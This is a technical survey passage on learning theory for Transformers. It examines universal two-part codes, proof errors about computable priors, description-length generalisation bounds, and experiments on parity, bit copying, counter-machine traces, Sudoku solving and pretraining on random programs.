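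A related argument uses a uniform prior over the weights. Suppose some weights make a looped Transformer simulate a universal machine, and the rest store its program. A shorter program leaves more of the storage weights free to take any value, so the weight settings that encode it fill a larger share of the weight space. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, describes this share with the learning coefficient $\lambda$. The volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$. For two weights with loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, that volume is $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is only $w_1^2$, $w_2$ can take any value and $\lambda = 1/2$.

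For a smooth loss, each weight that matters adds at most 1/2 to $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is at most half the number of weights that the simulator and the program use. This bound grows in proportion to program length. The true value may be lower, since the network may have a simpler way to compute the same function. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) connects the two theories in this way to bound the prediction error of Bayesian learning on neural networks, even when the test data come from a different distribution. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) builds two-part codes from the same volumes by using a model's share of the weight space as its prior probability.

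### Programs that halt on every input

One step in the proof that a universal two-part code exists fails as written. The definition requires the prior to be lower semicomputable. According to *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), this means that a procedure can list all pairs $(h, q)$ in which the rational number $q$ is below $\alpha(h)$. Shaw and colleagues give a program the prior $2^{-|h|}$ if it halts with valid logits on every input and 0 otherwise, and state that this prior is lower semicomputable. If it were, a procedure could list exactly the programs that halt with valid logits on every input by listing those whose prior is above 0, which is impossible.

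No procedure can produce this list if there are infinitely many inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$. Suppose a procedure produced the list $z_1, z_2, \dots$. Let $g(x_i)$ be the logits that $z_i$ returns for $x_i$, with 1 added to the first logit. This $g$ is computable on every input, so some $z_k$ on the list must compute it. But $g$ and $z_k$ give different logits for $x_k$.

Shaw and colleagues allow the mapping from programs to functions to be partial, meaning that a program may never halt on some inputs. This repairs the proof if the prior changes as well. Suppose the machine works in two stages. It first reads its program, without looking at the input, and writes down the description of a function. Then it runs this description on $x$. Every program $h$ that completes the first stage gets the prior $2^{-|h|}$, even if the second stage never halts. This prior can be approximated from below by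 running the first stage of all programs in parallel and raising a program's prior from 0 to $2^{-|h|}$ when it completes that stage. The priors add up to at most 1 because no such program is a prefix of another. The comparison with other codes still works because a decoder followed by a codeword completes the first stage.

*Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* likewise predicts sequences using a class that includes a model for every program of a universal machine. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, instead restricts the class to machines that always halt if they get enough bits. This makes a universal distribution computable, but it is then universal only for that class.

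The repair changes the benchmark $C(Y \mid X)$. The shortest program for a dataset may now run forever on an input outside it. To make it always halt, one has to add a time limit, and describing a large enough limit can take more than a constant number of bits. The minimum in $C(Y \mid X)$ therefore has to include partial functions. The codes for Transformers don't have this problem, because within a fixed bound the machine reads only a bounded prefix of its input, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

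### Raising the resource bound

Shaw and colleagues also state that $C_{T,R}(Y \mid X)$ falls to $C(Y \mid X)$, up to a constant, as the resource bound grows. Their reason is that $K_{T,R}(f)$ falls to $K_T(f)$, but it does not when $f$ is parity on strings of every length. No program computes parity on all of these strings within a fixed bound, so $K_{T,R}(\text{parity})$ is infinite for every $R$, although $K(\text{parity})$ is small.

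The error is slight for any particular dataset. If the longest string has $\ell$ symbols, a program can compute the parity of the first $\ell$ symbols and stop. This program fits the data and halts within a large enough bound. It must contain a number that is at least $\ell$, but that number can have a very short description. For strings of up to a million symbols, it can be $2^{20}$. The extra length grows extremely slowly with $\ell$, but no constant independent of the data bounds it. This is because only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, and each of those that qualify reads only a bounded number of symbols.

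Convergence does hold if the inputs have a maximum length, as they do in deployed Transformers. Some $R$ is then large enough for the shortest program for $f$ on every input, and $K_{T,R}(f)$ equals $K_T(f)$ from that $R$ on. The maximum length also makes the original prior lower semicomputable, because one can run a program on all of the finitely many inputs and wait for every run to halt.

### Constants and minima

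The additive constant can be larger than the dataset. If a rival code's decoder takes 10,000 bits, the guarantee is useless for 1,000 binary labels, which a uniform model encodes in 1,000 bits. For ten million labels, the same constant is 0.1% of the uniform model's code length. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that these constants become large in comparisons with specialised methods that exploit background information. They also note that description length depends on the language. For example, someone who has memorised *Hamlet* needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to reproduce it. They propose measuring program length relative to all the information a learner already has.

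Shaw and colleagues acknowledge the problem of constants and add that a finite Transformer's code constrains the description length of only some of the functions it can represent. Because imitating a Turing machine is often a poor use of a Transformer, they recommend flexible priors and treat the construction as a worst-case bound on the best achievable code length.

The guarantees also apply only to the minimum of the objective. With unlimited resources, no algorithm can find that minimum in general. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* shows that an algorithm can approach the best two-part code length from above but can't compute it to any reasonable precision. With finite resources, the minimum exists, but training may not reach it. In the parity experiment, the trained model took 2.8 million bits to describe, while hand-built weights took about 870.

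A universal code also needs a short description for only one setting of the weights per function. Other settings that compute the same function may have far longer descriptions. Shaw and colleagues therefore warn that such a code isn't necessarily useful for choosing between networks trained with a different objective.

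## What universality implies about learning

Universality theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that a Transformer trained on examples of a computable function will learn that function. That conclusion needs further assumptions. Either the examples must rule out the other functions the network could represent, or the training objective must favour the right function among those that fit. The optimiser must also find weights that do well on this objective. If the network has to handle longer inputs than those in training, the rule it learned must work on them too, which cannot be checked using the training data.

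### How many examples are enough

The more functions a class of networks can represent, the more examples it takes to single one out. If the class contains every computable rule for sorting strings into two labels, no fixed number of examples is enough to learn every rule from every source of strings.

To see why, fix a number of examples $m$ and choose any $2m$ strings. Each example is one of these strings, picked at random, and a coin toss decides each string's label. The resulting rule is always computable, because a program can contain a table of $2m$ labels. After $m$ examples, the learner has seen at most half of the strings, and their labels give no information about the rest. On average it gets half of the unseen strings wrong, so its average error is at least 1/4. At least one table must give an error as large as this average. So for every $m$ and every learning method, there is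 a computable rule on which the method's average error after $m$ examples is at least 1/4.

The hard rules in this argument have long descriptions, since a typical table of $2m$ coin tosses has no program much shorter than $2m$ bits. Rules with short descriptions need fewer examples. Suppose a prefix code, fixed before anyone sees the data, gives each hypothesis $h$ a codeword of $\ell(h)$ bits. If $h$ is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, it fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Choose $\varepsilon$ separately for each hypothesis so that this probability equals $\delta\, 2^{-\ell(h)}$. The numbers $2^{-\ell(h)}$ add up to at most 1, so the chance that any hypothesis fits all the examples despite an error above its $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis that fits all $n$ examples therefore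 satisfies

$$\text{error}(h) \ \le\ 1 - \big(\delta\, 2^{-\ell(h)}\big)^{1/n} \ \le\ \frac{\ell(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Shaw and colleagues used 100,000 training examples in their parity experiment, where the hand-set weights take 870 bits to describe and the trained weights take 2.8 million. At 99% confidence, an 870-bit hypothesis that fits every example has an error of at most $(603 + 4.6)/100{,}000$, or about 0.6%. For 2.8 million bits, the same formula gives an upper limit of 1,940%, which is uninformative. The tighter middle expression falls below 1/2 only if $\ell(h) + \log_2(1/\delta) < n$, so the bound improves on guessing only if the network's description is shorter than the list of training labels.

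The description length of 870 bits is for the weights under a prior fitted to those same weights, and does not include a description of the prior. If describing the prior took another 1,000 bits, the bound would rise to 1.3%. The description length of 2.8 million bits is for one particular code. A better code might describe the same trained network more briefly, but the description would have to be shorter than 100,000 bits to make a difference.

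Under a universal code, $\ell(h)$ is at most the length of the shortest program for $h$ plus a constant. If we ignore the constant, about 70,000 examples are enough to learn any function with a 1,000-bit program to within 1% error. The learner can do this by finding a program of that length that fits the examples, but there are about $2^{1000}$ candidates, so the main difficulty is the search rather than the number of examples.

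In *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, Wei, Chen and Ma (2022) say that a class of networks approximates a class of functions only if, for each function, minimising some training loss on a limited number of examples gives a network with a small error on new inputs. They proved that Transformers meet this condition for Turing machines that run for at most $T$ steps, with a number of examples polynomial in the alphabet size, the number of states and $\log T$. Their definition assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss, so it does not cover failures of the optimiser.

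### Parity on longer strings

All these bounds apply only to new inputs from the same distribution as the training examples. Shaw and colleagues trained on strings of 1 to 20 symbols and tested on strings of 21 to 40, so the bounds don't cover their test. A program that computes parity for strings of up to 20 symbols and answers "even" for anything longer would also fit every training example, but it would be right on only about half of the longer strings.

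That program is slightly longer than one that only computes parity, because it also has to check the string's length. A learner that minimised description length would therefore choose the shorter program. This suggests that a description-length objective might improve generalisation to longer strings, which the experiment tested. The networks had two attention heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers.

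| Starting weights | Objective and optimiser | Model cost (bits) | Cost of training labels (bits) | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length, Adam | 2,810,000 | 236 | 60.4% |
| Random | Description length, SGD | 2,440,000 | 158,000 | 49.6% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

Under the ordinary objective, the trained network needed 25 bits to encode 100,000 labels, or 0.00025 bits per label. Further training could reduce this loss very little, even though the network was wrong on nearly half of the longer strings.

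The 60.4% from the description-length objective could mean that short descriptions don't favour the right rule, or that the optimiser failed to find a short description. The hand-set weights support the second explanation. They fit the data perfectly with a total description length of 870 bits, while the total for the trained weights is over 3,000 times as long. The trained weights also do worse than a uniform model, which would need about 100,000 bits.

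SGD, a simpler optimiser than Adam, did worse still. It used 1.58 bits to encode each label, more than the one bit needed when guessing. Shaw and colleagues conclude that the objective is sensitive to how it is optimised. They did not try every initialisation, and they found that the network fitted the data only if its distributions over weights were narrow at the start.

The result does not establish that the minimum of the objective always generalises. The hand-set weights give only an upper bound on the minimum, and a network with an even shorter description might behave differently on longer strings. Setting the weights by hand also required knowing the parity algorithm.

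### Copying four bits

To study optimisation separately from generalisation, Shaw and colleagues trained a small MLP to copy four bits, using all 16 possible inputs as training data.

The network has 16 hidden units, but a hand-set solution needs only four of them. Hidden unit $i$ computes $\max(0, 20x_i - 10)$, which is 10 when the bit $x_i$ is 1 and 0 otherwise. The output unit multiplies this by 20 and subtracts 10, giving 190 or −10, and a sigmoid function turns these into probabilities of almost exactly 1 and about 0.00005. All 148 weights and biases are 20, 0 or −10. Under a shared prior with narrow peaks at these three values, the common value 0 takes few bits to encode, and the whole network takes 98.7 bits, less than one bit per parameter.

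From random starting weights, the best total was 337 bits, with 224 for the weights and 112 for the labels. The network copied every bit correctly, so accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. When training counted the bits for the weights in full, the optimiser reduced them to 2.9, but accuracy fell to 54% and the labels took 2,640 bits.

The learned prior had a single broad peak instead of several narrow ones, which Shaw and colleagues consider one likely cause of the failure. This collapse probably sustains itself. The random starting weights form one cloud, and the prior adapts to them by forming one broad peak. That peak barely favours any particular value, so the weights stay spread out. Shaw and colleagues suggest optimisation methods that prevent the collapse, or different codes.

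Some objectives have the opposite defect, because they rank the right weights below others. Shaw and colleagues cite Abudy and colleagues (2025), who started recurrent networks from perfect weights for algorithmic tasks. Penalties on weight size pushed the networks away from these solutions, but a description-length objective did not. A better optimiser would not help with such a penalty, because it would move away from the perfect solution faster.

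### A learner that always finds the simplest network

Jiang and colleagues proved a guarantee about longer inputs for their softmax decoders with chain of thought, using an idealised learning procedure from Huang and colleagues' 2025 framework for length generalisation. The procedure assigns every Transformer a penalty that grows with its number of heads, its precision, and the ranks and sizes of its weight matrices. At stage $n$, it picks a network that matches the target on every input of up to about $n/2$ symbols and whose penalty is within $1/n$ of the lowest possible for such networks.

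The theorem assumes that a single network can compute the target at every length. Under this assumption, there is some $N_0$ such that every network the learner picks after stage $N_0$ is correct on all inputs, including those far longer than any in the training data. In the chain-of-thought version, the target includes the intermediate tokens, so the training data include the steps of the computation as well as the answers.

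The proof works roughly by elimination. The correct network has a fixed penalty, so the learner never has to accept one with a much higher penalty. Only finitely many networks stay under that limit, because the penalty restricts the number of possible weight settings. Each wrong network makes its first mistake at some input length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include all these mistakes, only correct networks remain.

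The theorem gives no value for $N_0$, and no algorithm can calculate one in general from the size of the network. A counting network can work out the value of every counter at every step of a counter machine's run, so it can be built to accept a string only if it is the complete record of a halting run of a particular machine. If that machine halts after a trillion steps, the network rejects every string shorter than the record. On shorter training strings, it matches a simpler network that rejects everything, and the idealised learner picks the simpler one. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient training length, one could decide whether the machine ever halts by checking all the records up to that length, but no algorithm can decide this for every counter machine.

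The assumptions are also far from practice. There are more than $10^{30}$ binary strings of up to 100 symbols, so no one can train on all of them. The learner must also find a solution close to the lowest possible penalty, and this kind of search failed in the parity and copying experiments. Jiang and colleagues point to later studies that analyse learning from finite data.

### Learning to write a machine's steps

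Jiang and colleagues also trained small decoders from scratch to write out the transitions of counter machines for five arithmetic tasks, including primality, divisibility and multiplication. Numbers were written in unary, as a row of identical letters, or in binary, as a string of 0s and 1s. The training inputs had up to 100 symbols and the test inputs up to 300. An output counted as correct only if every token of the trace matched.

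| Input format | Layers | Accuracy, 1–100 symbols | 101–200 symbols | 201–300 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unary, no position information | 1 to 4 | 99.90–100% | 99.96–100% | 99.70–100% |
| Binary, with relative positions | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary, no position information | 6 | 64.4–95.0% | 0.02–0.40% | 0% |

The gap between the second and third rows fits the theory, which requires relative position information when the order of symbols matters. The network without that information was much larger and still failed completely on the longest strings.

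These figures are weaker evidence about arithmetic than they look, because the inputs in the unary experiments were random strings of letters. A well-formed divisibility problem is a row of a's followed by a row of b's, and a random string of 50 symbols takes that form about once in 22 trillion cases. Nearly all the longer strings were therefore malformed, and the network only had to reproduce what the machine does with them.

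The binary experiments cannot have used the method from the Turing-completeness proof, because it writes far too many tokens. In the unary format, the traces contain one transition per input symbol. If the binary traces do too, no counter machine could check multiplication this way at every length, because after reading the first two numbers its counters could hold only polynomially many values, while there are exponentially many possible products. The networks learned to imitate a machine step by step on strings three times longer than those in training, but this doesn't show that they learned to multiply.

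Another approach is to have the decoder copy the whole tape at each step with small changes, as Hou and colleagues did in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2025). According to Jiang and colleagues, the guarantee for that method holds only if no sequence of a certain fixed length repeats, a condition that long texts are unlikely to meet.

### Sudoku with and without summaries

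Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether their theorems about size and precision predict what training achieves. They trained decoders to imitate a program that solves Sudoku puzzles by trial and error. At each step, the program picks the empty cell with the fewest possible digits, lists those digits and tries the smallest. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back to the latest choice with an untried digit. They drew the training puzzles from a collection of about four million difficult ones.

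Some of the networks wrote a summary after about 512 tokens, listing the digits given in the puzzle and the choices currently in force, and then continued from this list alone. With summaries, six layers were enough, and adding more barely improved accuracy. Two further training runs from different random starts gave similar results.

Networks of the same size without summaries had to keep the whole record in their context. They worked when trained on records of up to 8,192 tokens. When Brösamle and Eckstein raised the limit to 16,384, the networks began to fail on records much shorter than that.

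In theory, this failure can be fixed with more bits per number, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, or with a larger network, as in Brösamle and Eckstein's. Going from six layers to eight, still with 16-bit numbers, fixed the failure at 16,384 tokens. Switching to 32-bit numbers while keeping six layers made no difference.

The experiment supports the direction of the second theory's prediction, but not its numbers. For a context of 16,384 tokens, the construction needs 43 layers even before adding those that repair rounding errors. The trained network managed with eight, so it must use some other method. Extra layers also help with many tasks for reasons unrelated to Turing machines. Training the six-layer network for two and a half times as long improved its accuracy on shorter records but not on the longest ones. Brösamle and Eckstein acknowledge that only longer runs with other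 settings could show that six layers are too few.

A larger, 12-layer network that wrote summaries learned only from puzzles whose full records had at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, whose records run from one to nine million tokens. To solve 92 puzzles of that length, the network can make at most about one fatal mistake per 12 million tokens.

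A harder Sudoku takes more steps but no more space, because the grid always has 81 cells. Each segment between summaries therefore looks like the segments in the training data, and the network never has to generalise to longer contexts. It would have to on a task whose working notes grow with the input, such as multiplying ever longer numbers.

The Sudoku and counter-machine networks learned from complete records of the steps, whereas the parity networks saw only the final answer. The contrast in results is not surprising, because training on answers alone leaves the optimiser to find the whole algorithm. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that logarithmic depth is enough to run any finite automaton, but they note that Transformers are difficult to train even on these simple tasks, so the theorem overestimates what training finds.

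### Training on random programs

One response to these difficulties is to train a network on the outputs of many random programs, so that it learns to recognise patterns in them. Bloem traces the idea to *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), in which Grau-Moya and colleagues ran a universal Turing machine on random bits and trained a network to predict its output. They aimed to approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that predicts by averaging over all programs, with each program of $k$ bits weighted by about $2^{-k}$.

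The method gets around the coin-toss argument through its weights. A table of $2m$ random labels has a weight of only about $2^{-2m}$, so it barely affects the method's predictions, while rules with short programs are learned quickly. Bloem proves that if a computable source has a positive weight $w$ in the average, the total expected extra loss from predicting with the average instead of the source is at most about $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, however long the sequence. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 1,000 bits.

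Bloem replaced the universal machine with small recurrent networks with random weights. Such a network turns random characters into partly predictable text, and feeding its output into another random network adds further structure. A Transformer trained only on about 20 million of these sequences predicted Wikipedia articles, a German book and code better than a simple statistical model fitted to the same context, and larger Transformers did better. In further training on Wikipedia or the Linux source code, a Transformer pretrained this way reached about the same final accuracy as one that started from random weights, but needed roughly a million fewer samples.

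The method did much worse on several simple artificial sources. One of them repeatedly emits six random bits followed by the same six bits in reverse, so a perfect predictor needs only half a bit per character. A Transformer could easily represent this rule, but Bloem's did not learn it. On most of the artificial sources, it did no better than the simple statistical model.

Bloem lists some reasons why the training data fall short of the universal ideal. All the sequences have 512 characters, and the chance that a sequence has passed through $n$ random networks in a row falls exponentially with $n$, so the training data rarely include the result of a long computation. In theory, repeated passes can simulate a universal machine for any given number of steps, but the weight of such a computation in the mixture also shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.
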